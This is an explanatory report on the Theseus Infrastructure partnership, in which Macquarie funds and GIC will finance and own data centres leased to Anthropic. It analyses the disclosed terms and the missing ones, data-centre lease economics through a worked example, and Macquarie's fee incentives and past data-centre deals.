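# Macquarie and GIC as Financiers of Anthropic's Data Centres: The Theseus Infrastructure Partnership

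## What Macquarie, GIC and Anthropic agreed in August 2026

Theseus Infrastructure is a venture that will build data centres, at first mainly in the United States, and lease them to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic announced it on 10 August 2026 with the venture's two investors: Macquarie Asset Management, which runs infrastructure funds, and GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves. Macquarie and GIC will own Theseus and provide most of the equity for each data centre.

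A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. AI companies fill theirs with accelerators, specialised chips such as GPUs and TPUs that train and run models. These chips use so much electricity that the industry states a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) of power; 1,000 MW make a gigawatt. A data centre costs its owners money for years before it earns any. An AI company can pay for one itself, or it can sign a long lease and leave the cost to investors, who then depend on the rent. Some investors regard a data centre with such a lease as infrastructure, like a toll road or a power line, while others see a concentrated bet on a few technology companies. It is hard to judge which view fits Theseus better, because the partners published an outline of the deal but almost none of its terms.

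### The three parties

Anthropic, the future tenant, is a public benefit corporation based in San Francisco. It must therefore balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic was still a private company when the Theseus investors made their announcement in August. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, which *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported as valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares now trade on Nasdaq, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) described the debut as the biggest ever on a stock market. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares, for about $79 billion before costs. As a listed company, it must now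 publish its accounts every quarter.

Macquarie is a fund manager owned by Macquarie Group, a listed Australian financial company. For a fee, it invests money that clients such as pension funds and insurers commit to its funds, and most of the gain or loss goes to those clients. The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* puts the money under Macquarie's management at $497.6 billion at the end of March 2026, without stating whether those are American or Australian dollars. Chief Investment Officer's *Anthropic, GIC, Macquarie Team Up on Data Center Development* names Macquarie Group itself as the partner, although the owners of Theseus will be funds that Macquarie manages. Similarly, Macquarie Group reported that Macquarie had agreed to sell the data-centre company Aligned "on behalf of two of its privately managed infrastructure funds", alongside other investors. Nobody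 has said which funds will put money into Theseus, so it is not possible to tell whose savings will be invested.

GIC is a sovereign wealth fund that Singapore founded in 1981 to manage the country's foreign reserves. It holds shares, bonds, property and infrastructure in more than 40 countries. It has no outside clients whose money it must return by a fixed date, and its gains and losses change the size of the reserves. GIC also co-led Anthropic's funding round in May 2026 (GIC, 2026), so it already held shares in Anthropic, the tenant, when it joined Theseus.

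### The terms

Everything publicly known about the agreement is in a three-paragraph joint statement that Macquarie (2026) and its partners issued from New York, San Francisco and Singapore. They described Theseus as a "platform", which to infrastructure investors means a company that develops and owns a series of similar projects and finances each one separately. Usually, the platform employs the people who find land, negotiate for power and supervise builders, while each data centre belongs to a separate company with its own lease and loan. The partners did not say whether Theseus will follow this pattern, but they did distinguish the platform from the projects, a distinction that matters for the financing.

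The Macquarie funds and GIC will own the platform together. Their promise about the projects was narrower: to "fund the majority of the equity for each project". Equity is the owners' money. Owners get only what remains after the project has paid everyone it owes, so they are the first to lose money when something goes wrong. Project debt is a loan to a single project. The lender has a claim on that project's income and assets, and is paid before the owners.

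Macquarie's clients and GIC could keep the promise to provide a majority of the equity by paying a small share of a project's cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a data centre costs $1 billion, with $700 million from lenders and $300 million from the owners. A majority of the equity is then anything above $150 million, or 15% of the cost. If the lease fails and the owners have to sell for $800 million, the lenders get their $700 million back. The owners keep $100 million, so they lose two thirds of their money although the building lost only a fifth of its value. At a sale price of $700 million, they lose everything. Macquarie's clients and GIC would thus carry most of the first loss on each project, even if they paid only a small part of its cost.

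Several press reports were unclear about who would fund the data centres. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic "will not own them, will not build them, and will not fund them", but two paragraphs later correctly reported that the investors would supply the majority of the equity. Chief Investment Officer described the platform as "owned and funded by" the investors, which omits the word "majority" and leaves out any lenders. *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, stayed closer to the original wording with "a bulk of the equity". The partners have not said who will supply the remaining equity.

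Anthropic is one candidate for the minority share. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that the company expects a growing portion of its computing spending to be capital expenditure and other commitments, including leases. According to the same filing, some of Anthropic's cloud providers and chip partners have put capital or credit support into its build-out, so one of them might take a share. Other investors might too, as they did at Aligned. If Anthropic took the minority share, it would, as the tenant, pay part of its rent to itself, and if it failed, the projects would lose that rent and have a co-owner with no money to add. If a large cloud company took the share, the projects would gain an owner with far more money. All of this is guesswork for now, but nothing the partners wrote rules out Anthropic funding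 the sites.

Theseus will develop the sites, but the partners wrote that all the parties "will work together to identify and develop new sites". This gives Anthropic, as the tenant, a say in where the buildings go and presumably in how they look inside. It also means that Theseus will build new data centres rather than buy existing ones.

Anthropic will be the "anchor tenant" of each site, meaning the main tenant, whose lease makes the project financeable. The term comes from shopping centres. In Global Data Center Hub's example, a store chain signs a 20-year lease before the mall exists, and the developer borrows from a bank against that lease. An anchor tenant need not be the only tenant, and the statement is ambiguous about whether Anthropic will be. Its title refers to "dedicated data center infrastructure", and the text promises that each facility will be purpose-built for Anthropic's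 needs, which is why The Next Web took the sites to be for Anthropic alone. But "anchor tenant" would allow Theseus to let spare space to somebody else. A second tenant would give the owners modest protection, but they should not count on finding one for buildings designed around Anthropic.

The partners agreed on an "initial focus on the United States" but did not commit to a state or county, and they could expand to other countries later. They expect to create thousands of construction jobs, as well as permanent ones, but gave no specific figures for either. Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumer electricity prices caused by the sites.

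### What the partners left out

Besides the name of whoever will hold the minority share, the partners published nothing on these points:

- **Amounts.** There is no total, no budget for a first site, and no split between GIC and the Macquarie funds. The partners wrote only of "significant capital investment", and Bloomberg reported that they shared no details on planned spending or the size of the projects.
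- **Capacity, sites and dates.** Theseus could be planning a few hundred megawatts or several gigawatts.
- **The lease.** "Long-term" is the only description of its length, and the rent is unknown. Some of Anthropic's other arrangements for power and data centres run for an initial 20 years with an escalator, a yearly increase written into the contract, as Global Data Center Hub found in the company's prospectus. A Theseus lease may well resemble them. No published document ties it to those terms.
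- **Debt.** Neither the word nor any lender appears in the statement. Owners of large data centres normally borrow much of the cost, and the phrase "majority of the equity" makes most sense if Theseus will do so too, but how much it will borrow decides how thin the owners' cushion is.
- **Credit support.** This is a promise by a stronger company to pay if the tenant does not. Google gave one for a $35 billion loan with which Anthropic leases chips at five data centres, according to Business Standard. Whether anyone will stand behind the rent that Anthropic owes Theseus is perhaps the most valuable missing fact of all for an investor.
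- **The accelerators.** "Data center infrastructure" can mean the building with its power and cooling, or the building with the chips inside.

Theseus probably won't own the accelerators, though this is an inference from what Anthropic does elsewhere. Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic's prospectus as describing a strategy "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Under the approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that others operate for it. If Theseus fits that approach, it will own long-lived buildings and electrical equipment, and somebody else will own the chips, which age much faster. That would make the investment more like infrastructure.

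The Theseus announcement gave less detail than the one Anthropic (2025) published in November 2025 about its plan for American data centres with the developer Fluidstack. The earlier announcement included a sum ($50 billion), two states (Texas and New York), a schedule (sites opening during 2026) and job numbers (about 800 permanent and 2,400 in construction). The Fluidstack programme is separate, and none of its figures apply to Theseus. Theseus adds a new landlord, but Anthropic was already renting most of what it used. The change is therefore probably smaller than The Next Web suggested when it described Anthropic as moving from spending its own capital to paying rent. In the first half of 2026, with the Fluidstack programme under way, Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, while by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

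### Signed contracts and later news

It is unclear how firm the agreement was in August, or whether it has become firmer since. Bloomberg reported that the three "formed" a partnership, but the investors' lawyers described it as still to come. Simpson Thacher's notice of the same day is titled *Macquarie Asset Management and GIC to Form Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) and says the firm "is representing" a consortium of the two investors, which suggests that the work was still in progress. The joint statement also uses the future tense, and it quotes no executive from any of the three. No known public document confirms final contracts.

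Theseus involves at least two layers of contract. One is the agreement among the partners on who owns Theseus, who makes decisions and how much each must contribute. This could have existed in August, in full or in outline. The other is the leases. The partners still had to identify sites, so they almost certainly had no leases on particular buildings. They may have agreed a model lease in advance, but only a lease on a particular building is of much use to a lender.

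The list of lawyers in Simpson Thacher's notice is a small clue that the work was at the stage of founding a company with its own managers and staff. It includes specialists in mergers and acquisitions, tax, antitrust and intellectual property, and three in executive pay and employee benefits. It includes no lawyers for bank loans or land purchases, whom a first construction project would need, though another firm may be doing that part.

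As of 6 December 2026, almost four months after the announcement, news searches found no site or chief executive for Theseus, and no coverage from after August. The partnership may still have made progress, because a land purchase, permit application or loan can sit unnoticed in a local register for months, often under the name of a project company that journalists would not connect with Theseus.

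Anthropic's reported obligations also do not show whether it has signed a Theseus lease. The figure of $321.4 billion for leases is from 30 June, before the announcement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a later total of about $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, including those Anthropic signed after the end of September. That total could include a Theseus lease, but it is not possible to tell from the total alone.

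## How a leased data centre makes or loses money for its owner

The owner of a leased data centre collects rent every year and can later sell the building, possibly for more than it cost. The owner's profit depends mostly on the construction cost, the rent, the interest rate on the debt, and the price a buyer will pay for the finished site. The Theseus partners have published none of these figures, but recent American deals give a rough enough idea of each to work through an example.

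### From bare land to a sale

A developer starts by securing land and applying for a connection to the electricity grid. Land makes up only about 7% of the cost of a new site, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. But land without power is of little use to a data-centre tenant, and the property broker JLL warns investors in its forecast, *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), that sites without secured power increasingly end up stranded. The owners normally pay for this stage with equity, because a bank has no lease to lend against yet.

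Once a tenant has signed, the owners can borrow for construction. During construction, they spend most of the money and receive no income. Power equipment is the largest item, at 21% of the total in Cushman & Wakefield's figures, ahead of the building's shell and groundwork at 17%. Another 16% is a reserve for unexpected costs. A realistic budget also has to include the interest that builds up on the construction loan.

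Rent begins when the owner hands over working capacity. How much of it the owner keeps depends on who pays the running costs. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Large cloud companies often accept such leases, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Operators that rent space to several tenants are beginning to use them too, according to the broker CBRE's *State of the Market* for the first half of 2026. CBRE also found more take-or-pay clauses for electricity, which can oblige a tenant to pay for 60% to 85% of the power it has reserved even if it uses less.

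A finished building with a paying tenant is much safer to lend against than a building site. Owners therefore try to replace the construction loan with longer or cheaper debt, often by selling bonds that they repay from the rent. Such bond sales reached $27 billion in 2025, according to *Data Center Leases*, a report by the rating agency KBRA. JLL forecasts more than $700 billion in long-term loans over the 30 months from mid-2026 (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*). If the building is worth more than it cost, the new loan can be larger than the old one, and the owners can take out the difference in cash without selling anything.

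The last step is the sale, which frees the owners' money for another project. The American market for these sales is small relative to the amount of construction. MSCI's *Data-Center Capital Markets Mature as Hyperscale Exits Grow* (2026) found that worldwide sales of single data centres set records in 2024 and 2025. But the year-end edition of CBRE's *State of the Market* counted only about $3 billion of investment in operating North American data centres in 2025, nearly 50% less than the year before. A few deals therefore strongly influence estimates of what a finished site is worth.

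### Building costs and rents

Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 estimates for building a data centre in the US and Canada range from $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW, excluding chips. The average has risen 21% since late 2024. Cleary Gottlieb gives a range of $8 million to $14 million per MW for a building suited to AI, while CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* puts the most demanding projects at $14 million to $16 million. An estimate of $12 million per MW falls within the first two ranges, but may be too low for a site that has to cool very dense racks of accelerators.

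Landlords quote rent in dollars per kilowatt of capacity per month. In mid-2025, tenants leasing more than 20 MW paid an average of $129, while those leasing 5 to 20 MW paid $144, according to JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025). Asking rents for 10 MW or more rose by 6.7% in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE. In Northern Virginia, where almost nothing is vacant, CBRE's *Colocation Insights* gives $160 to $185 for leases of that size. Steele reports that rents have grown by an average of 9% a year since 2020.

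The usual way to compare rent with cost is the yield on cost, which is a year's rent after running costs, divided by what the project cost to build. At $12 million per MW, a 9% yield on cost needs net rent of $1.08 million per MW a year, or $90 per kilowatt a month. Assuming running costs take a quarter of the rent, JLL's average of $129 would leave about $97. The yield would then be 9.7% on a building that cost $12 million per MW, but only 7.8% on one that cost $15 million. So 9% looks reasonable for an ordinary site, but a developer would need above-average rent to reach it on an expensive one.

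Some owners have done far better. In June 2026 the data-centre company Digital Realty bought out the investment firm Blackstone's share in three Northern Virginia sites totalling 288 MW. The price valued the sites at $7.8 billion, or about $27 million per MW, according to Converge Digest's *Digital Realty Takes Greater Control of 288 MW Northern Virginia Data Center* (2026). Judging by their ownership split, two of the three sites probably came from a venture that the same companies formed in 2023. That venture planned about 500 MW in Virginia, Frankfurt and Paris for roughly $7 billion, or about $14 million per MW, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Virginia sites may therefore be worth nearly twice what they cost.

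Planning on a repeat would be a mistake. The $7.8 billion is the value of the sites once they are complete and earning full rent, which Digital Realty expects only in 2027 and 2028. Other prices are much lower. CBRE lists a 72 MW site in the same region that sold for $860 million, or about $12 million per MW, and MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026) found that the most common price in 2025 was $10 million to $15 million per MW. An owner who built for $12 million per MW would make little or no profit in the bottom half of that range.

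### Interest rates and sale prices

Borrowing became cheaper in the first half of 2026 and then more expensive again. In June the developer Applied Digital paid 7% on $1.59 billion of bonds for a site let to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. The rate had been 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CBRE reports a lower rate, 6.25%, for a campus in Indiana let to Fluidstack. Both sites were financed with junk bonds, which rating agencies consider riskier than investment-grade debt.

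By August even investment-grade borrowers were paying more than that. QTS, a data-centre company owned by Blackstone, sold $3.9 billion of investment-grade bonds for a Georgia site linked to Microsoft. Investors sought about six times as many bonds as QTS offered, but it still paid 7.23%, according to 鲍 in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*, citing Bloomberg. In September the owners of a Virginia site leased only to CoreWeave paid 9.25%. That was about 2.7 percentage points more than other bonds with the same rating, 赵 reported in *AI算力融资正被重新定价*. The rating agency S&P called the dependence on one tenant with weak credit a key risk.

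Borrowing was no easier in the autumn. The average junk bond yielded 8.41% in mid-October, an 18-month high, and one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). The volume of debt may be part of the reason. MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026) counts $37 billion of junk bonds for American data centres by late October, more than four times the total for 2025. In November QTS cut another planned debt sale from $800 million to about $300 million. 金融界's *AI融资热潮下的冷信号* (2026) reports that some investors found the return too low, while others already held as much QTS debt as their limits allowed.

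A reasonable estimate of the interest rate on a new project was 6.5% in June and is closer to 7.5% for December. The December estimate holds only if lenders consider the tenant almost as creditworthy as Microsoft or a financially stronger company guarantees the rent. Steele reports that interest rates on construction loans are 2 to 3 percentage points higher when the tenant lacks strong credit.

Buyers express the price of a finished building as a capitalisation rate, which is the yearly net rent divided by the price. A building that earns $70 million a year in net rent and sells for $1 billion has a rate of 7%. If buyers wanted 8%, the same building would sell for only $875 million.

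This rate tends to follow the yield on US government bonds, which investors can buy without worrying about tenants. CBRE's rule of thumb at the end of 2025 was that good data centres sold at rates 1 to 1.5 percentage points above the ten-year yield. That yield was 4.85% in late November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026), so the rule now gives a rate of 5.85% to 6.35%.

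The Digital Realty purchase suggests that buyers want more than this. Its capitalisation rate was over 6.5%, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Digital Realty on Its Purchase of Blackstone Interest* (2026), even though the tenants had a very strong average credit rating of AA-. The government yield was then near 4.4%, according to CRE Daily's *Net Lease Cap Rates Tick Up as Retail Supply Surges in Q2*, so the gap was at least 2.1 points. The same gap today would mean a rate of about 7%. A site let to Anthropic without a guarantor would probably sell at a higher rate, which means a lower price.

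### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative, not the terms of Theseus. They describe a 100 MW building without accelerators, let to one tenant. The loan is interest-only, so the owners repay no principal until they sell or refinance. The building cost includes interest during construction, and the example leaves out taxes and fund managers' fees.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cost of building, at $12 million per MW | 1,200 |
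| Loan | 840 |
| Equity | 360 |
| Net rent per year, 9% of cost | 108 |
| Interest per year, at 7.5% | 63 |
| Left for the owners per year | 45 |
| Sale price at a 7% capitalisation rate | 1,543 |
| Equity after the sale and repayment of the loan | 703 |

The owners receive $45 million a year on the $360 million they put in, a return of 12.5%. With no debt they would have earned 9% on $1.2 billion. The loan lifts their return because they borrow at 7.5% and invest at 9%, and they keep the difference on every borrowed dollar:

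Return on equity = yield on cost + (debt ÷ equity) × (yield on cost − interest rate)

In the example, the owners' return is 9% + 2.33 × 1.5%, or 12.5%. If the interest rate is higher than the yield on cost, the second term is negative and the debt lowers the owners' return.

Lenders focus more on interest cover, which is net rent divided by interest. Here it is 1.71, so net rent could fall by about 42% before it failed to cover the interest.

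The building sells for 29% more than it cost. The lenders get back only what they lent, so the whole gain goes to the owners, whose $360 million becomes $703 million, an increase of 95%. This gain comes entirely from the difference between the 9% yield on the owners' cost and the 7% yield the buyer accepts. If the buyer also wanted 9%, the building would sell for what it cost.

Owners can get some of their money out early by refinancing instead of selling. Suppose a lender offers $1 billion, about 65% of the building's new value. The owners repay the $840 million they owe and keep $160 million, nearly half of what they put in. At the same 7.5% rate, their interest rises to $75 million a year and their interest cover falls to 1.44. They have less of their own money at risk, but a smaller fall in rent would now leave the project unable to cover its interest.

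### If the owners never sell

Infrastructure investors who intend to keep a building for the whole lease will need a loan that they pay off from the rent, because nobody can be sure what the site will be worth when the lease ends.

Suppose the lease runs for 20 years, the rent rises by 3% a year, and the owners repay the $840 million loan in equal yearly payments of about $82 million. This leaves them $26 million in the first year and $107 million in the last. Even if the site is worthless when the lease ends, they earn about 12% a year on their equity, counted from when the rent starts. If the lease and the loan last only 15 years, the return falls to about 5%.

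Residual value, what the site is worth after the lease, therefore matters much less with a 20-year lease than with a 15-year one, provided the tenant pays to the end. The Theseus partners' phrase "long-term" could describe either length.

### When things go wrong

Suppose the rent falls by 30%, to $75.6 million, because the tenant renegotiates or a replacement pays less. The owners then have $12.6 million left after interest, a return of 3.5% instead of 12.5%. The rent still covers the interest 1.2 times, but the owners would have earned more on government bonds.

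A fall in rent also lowers the sale price, and buyers who have just seen it happen are likely to want a higher capitalisation rate. The two effects multiply. This table shows what the owners' $360 million would be worth after a sale and repayment of the loan, in millions of dollars:

| Net rent | 6.5% rate | 7% rate | 8% rate | 9% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $108 million (as planned) | 822 | 703 | 510 | 360 |
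| $91.8 million (15% lower) | 572 | 471 | 308 | 180 |
| $75.6 million (30% lower) | 323 | 240 | 105 | 0 |

With 30% less rent and a rate of 9%, the building is worth $840 million, so the lenders are repaid in full and the owners lose all they put in. A rate of 9% is harsh but not absurd. CRE Daily reported an average of 7.9% for single-tenant offices in the second quarter of 2026, when government yields were lower than they are now. A data centre whose only tenant was in trouble could easily be less attractive than an office.

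A tenant with weak credit can reduce the owners' return even if it always pays its rent, because lenders charge more interest. At the 9.25% that the owners of the CoreWeave site paid in September, interest in the example would be $77.7 million, leaving the owners $30.3 million, a return of 8.4%. They would earn less than their lenders while taking the first loss, so they would have little reason to build. To keep the original $45 million, they would have to charge about $123 million a year in rent, or 10.2% of cost. A guarantee from a stronger company is therefore very valuable to a tenant like Anthropic, which would probably have to pay a higher rent for the same building without one.

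A delay costs the owners money even if the tenant stays committed. Suppose the site opens a year late, after the owners have spent the whole budget. They owe $63 million in interest and have no rent to pay it with, so they must put in that amount themselves, which raises their equity to $423 million and lowers their yearly return to 10.6%. The gain on a sale shrinks from 95% to 66%, and they wait a year longer for it. Cleary Gottlieb warns that a long delay can also give the tenant the right to cancel the lease.

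Rising building costs can reduce the owners' returns more than a delay can. Average costs have risen by 21% since late 2024. If this site's costs rose by as much after the parties had fixed the rent, it would cost $1.45 billion and the yield on cost would be 7.4%, slightly less than the interest rate. If the owners paid for the whole overrun, their yearly return would fall to 7.4% and their gain on a sale to 15%. Owners can protect themselves with a fixed-price building contract or a rent that rises with the final cost. Nobody outside the partnership knows whether Theseus will have either.

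### Inflation and fixed rent increases

Escalators of 3% or more a year are typical at present, according to JLL's figures in GlobeSt's *North American Data Center Vacancy to Remain Zero for Several Years* (2026), and the tenants in the Digital Realty deal agreed to about 3.6%. If prices in general rise faster than the escalator, the rent buys less every year. The effect is small at first but becomes large over a long lease. This table shows how much purchasing power the yearly rent loses after 20 increases:

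| Escalator | Inflation of 4% | Inflation of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25% | 38% |
| 3% | 18% | 32% |
| 3.6% | 7% | 24% |

An extra half a percentage point on the annual rent escalator is worth a good deal to the landlord over a 20-year lease. A triple-net lease also helps, because the tenant pays the rising costs of insurance, tax and repairs. If the rent is fixed and the landlord pays those costs, inflation reduces the value of the rent while the landlord's expenses rise.

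Inflation also reduces the real value of the debt, which helps the owners as long as their interest rate stays fixed. But many of these loans are much shorter than the leases. The QTS bonds and those for the CoreWeave site in Virginia both fall due after five years. Suppose the owners in the example have a 3% escalator and have to refinance after five years at 9.25%. Rent has grown to $125 million and interest to $77.7 million, leaving $47.5 million. That is slightly more than the $45 million they started with, but if inflation has run at 5%, it buys about 17% less.

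In September, CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* described growing worry among investors that inflation would force the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates. By 18 November, markets put the chance of an increase at the December meeting at 98%, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Mixed Ahead of Fed Minutes, Speeches* (2026).

### If the owner also buys the accelerators

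The calculations so far assume that the tenant brings its own chips. Cleary Gottlieb puts the cost of a data centre with chips and servers at $21 million to $31 million per MW, so the equipment adds roughly $13 million to $17 million per MW to the cost of the building. For the 100 MW site in the example, an owner who also bought the equipment would spend about $1.5 billion on it, on top of $1.2 billion for the building.

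Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of an accelerator at about seven years, compared with decades for the building, and notes that some people expect as little as three. To recover $1.5 billion, the owner needs $214 million a year over seven years or $500 million a year over three, before any interest or profit. The rent for the building is only $108 million a year.

An owner of both the building and the chips can charge much more than an owner of the building alone, and may make a large profit if the tenant signs a contract that lasts as long as the chips do. But if the tenant leaves after three years, the owner's chips have to compete with newer, more efficient ones. An owner of the building alone still has the power connection, the cooling and the shell, although it may have to upgrade them for the next generation of chips.

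## Why Macquarie takes part

In the worked example, the profit went to the investors who put up the $360 million of equity. In Theseus, those investors will mostly be Macquarie's clients and GIC. Macquarie itself will earn mainly fees, so a project can be worthwhile for Macquarie on terms that would disappoint an ordinary owner.

### How Macquarie earns money

The steadiest income is the base fee, a yearly percentage of clients' money. Clients in Macquarie's private-markets funds, which mostly own infrastructure, paid A$1,453 million in base fees in the year to March 2026, according to Macquarie's *2026 Management discussion and analysis* (2026). They had about A$218 billion with Macquarie at the end of that year, so the average fee was roughly 0.66%.

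Most of these funds charge the base fee on the money clients have committed, minus what the fund has already paid back, so selling a data-centre company reduces future fees. Private-markets base fees fell slightly in the year to March, partly because of such sales, despite new fundraising. To keep its fees from shrinking, Macquarie has to persuade clients to commit more, and few would if it could not invest the money they had already committed. It raised over A$20 billion in that year, invested over A$25 billion and had just over A$21 billion left to invest, according to Macquarie's *2026 Full Year Results Presentation* (2026).

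That remainder was worth about US$14.5 billion. Under the worked example's assumptions, a gigawatt of data centres would need US$3.6 billion of equity, so four gigawatts would use nearly all of it. Macquarie would not put it all into one venture, but few other kinds of project can take in so much money so quickly.

Macquarie's second kind of income is the performance fee, a share of clients' profits above a set return. Suppose clients put $100 million into a fund that owns one project, and the manager receives 20% of any profit above 8% a year. These terms are common, but the terms for Theseus are unknown. At 8% a year, $100 million would grow to $147 million in five years. If the fund then receives $195 million from selling the project, it has earned $48 million more than that, and the manager's share is $9.6 million. Base fees at Macquarie's average rate would bring in another $3.3 million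 over five years.

Many contracts give the manager more through a "catch-up" clause. The clients first receive their 8%, and the manager then takes most or all of the next profits until it has 20% of the total. With a full catch-up, the manager's share in this example would be $19 million.

Macquarie also makes gains on its own investments. In March it had A$3.0 billion invested alongside clients in its private-markets funds, and another A$0.7 billion in investments it had bought to start new funds.

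Macquarie Capital, a separate division of the group, also invests shareholders' money in data centres. Its head, Michael Silverton, told analysts in May that the sale of Prime Data Centers had brought a "very strong return". In October the division bought a stake of undisclosed size in Zerra DC, a Singapore-based developer, according to Morningstar's *Australia's Macquarie Invests in Singaporean Data-Center Developer* (2026). Neither investment is part of Theseus.

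### Macquarie's case for data centres

In May, three months before the Theseus announcement, Macquarie Group's chief executive, Shemara Wikramanayake, told analysts, "We don't know who the exact tech winners will be." But she expected demand for computing to accelerate, and with it demand for data centres, energy and cooling. On this view, an infrastructure investor can profit from AI without choosing between AI companies.

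This is a good argument for owning data centres with many tenants, but a weaker one for Theseus, which will build each site around Anthropic's needs. Macquarie is betting on Anthropic there, at least while nobody else would pay a similar rent for the same building.

Ben Way, who runs Macquarie, instead pointed to experience, saying that the group had invested in data centres for almost a decade and had earned better returns by starting early. In the Theseus announcement, Macquarie and its partners cited Macquarie's expertise in "developing, financing, and operating" digital infrastructure. Macquarie has also backed investment in the grid of Cleco, a Louisiana electric utility, since 2016. Cleco has signed its first major data-centre customer, which it expects to raise demand on its system by more than 10%. Macquarie's experience with the utility should help Theseus secure power for its sites.

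Macquarie has also become more dependent on this kind of investment. In December 2025 it sold its North American and European business in publicly traded shares and bonds to the Japanese group Nomura, partly to free capital for private markets. By March, infrastructure equity made up A$347 billion of the A$416 billion in its private-markets business.

### AirTrunk, Aligned and Applied Digital

AirTrunk, which builds data centres for large cloud companies in Asia and Australia, was Macquarie's first very large sale in the sector. A group led by Macquarie bought 88% of the company in 2020, valuing it at about A$3 billion. In September 2024 Macquarie and the Canadian pension investor PSP agreed to sell AirTrunk to a group led by Blackstone for more than A$24 billion. Both valuations include debt, and the second also includes future spending on projects AirTrunk had already committed to, so the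 eightfold difference between them doesn't measure the owners' return.

The sale of Aligned was larger still. When Macquarie first invested in April 2018, Aligned had two data centres with 85 MW between them, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025). When the sale closed on 21 July 2026, Macquarie (2026) counted 51 campuses and more than 6,400 MW, including planned capacity. The buyers were BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners, the Abu Dhabi technology investor MGX, and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a group formed to invest in AI data centres. They bought all of the equity at an enterprise value of about $40 billion and committed another $5 billion for expansion, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026).

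Enterprise value includes a company's debt, so the sellers received less than $40 billion. Macquarie has not published how much its clients invested over the eight years, so outsiders cannot calculate their gain.

The price comes to about $6 million per MW, half of what the building alone cost in the worked example. Much of the capacity did not exist yet, so the low figure does not mean that Aligned sold cheaply. The buyers were paying for finished buildings, sites, customers and a team that could build more. Theseus could one day be sold as a whole company too, and the buyer might also pay for its future projects. But Aligned served cloud companies and other businesses, whereas a buyer of Theseus would depend mainly on Anthropic.

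It is hard to say how much of this record is due to skill. Macquarie chose both companies before the AI boom and helped them expand, but the boom also raised the value of other owners' data centres. Macquarie is starting Theseus after building costs have risen and investors have put large sums into the sector. It announced the venture only 20 days after completing the Aligned sale. A sceptic could say that Macquarie sold a varied portfolio at a record price and then began a riskier one. Macquarie could reply that most of the profit comes from developing sites, so it makes sense to sell mature ones and start again.

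The financing of Applied Digital is closer to Theseus in one respect, because the main tenant is also a young AI company. In January 2025 Macquarie's funds agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Applied Digital's data centres, starting with $900 million for a campus in North Dakota that the company later let to CoreWeave. The funds invest mostly through preferred equity, which ranks behind debt but ahead of ordinary equity. It pays a dividend of 12.75% a year, and the funds also receive 15% of the ordinary equity in the business that owns the sites.

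Applied Digital's shareholders therefore lose money before Macquarie's clients do. The Theseus partners have mentioned no such protection. If the Macquarie funds and GIC hold ordinary equity, they will take the first losses, as Applied Digital's shareholders do in the earlier deal, but they will also control the platform and keep most of the gain if it succeeds.

### What the Aligned sale added to profit

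Macquarie's performance fees rose by A$544 million to A$1,381 million in the year to March 2026, and made up 29% of its income after credit losses and other charges. Frank Kwok, the group's chief financial officer, named the Aligned sale as one reason for the rise. Some of the fees came from co-investors, clients who had put money directly into Aligned alongside the funds. Others came from the fund MIP IV, for which Aligned was a major sale, and from funds with no stated connection to Aligned. The group did not publish a separate figure for Aligned, so its contribution could be anywhere from a small amount to several hundred million dollars or more.

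Macquarie Group recorded at least part of this income before the sale closed in July. It records a performance fee once it considers a reversal "highly improbable", and by March five months had passed since the sale was signed. Further fees may have followed at closing.

The group's next half-year profit, for the six months to September 2026, was A$2,478 million, 50% more than a year earlier. Morningstar analyst Nathan Zaia attributed the "lumpy" result to volatility and asset sales in a note listed on *MQG*, the firm's page about the group's shares. The group's commodities business earns more when energy prices swing, and in May management had expected to complete the sale of an aircraft-leasing business during the financial year. The jump therefore doesn't measure how well data centres are doing, and Theseus can hardly have contributed yet.

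### Which funds will invest, and for what return

MIP IV is an unlikely investor in Theseus because it is six or seven years old and has begun selling its assets, so it would be late to start buying bare land. A newer Macquarie fund for American infrastructure is more likely, perhaps together with co-investors, as at Aligned. Macquarie has not confirmed any of this.

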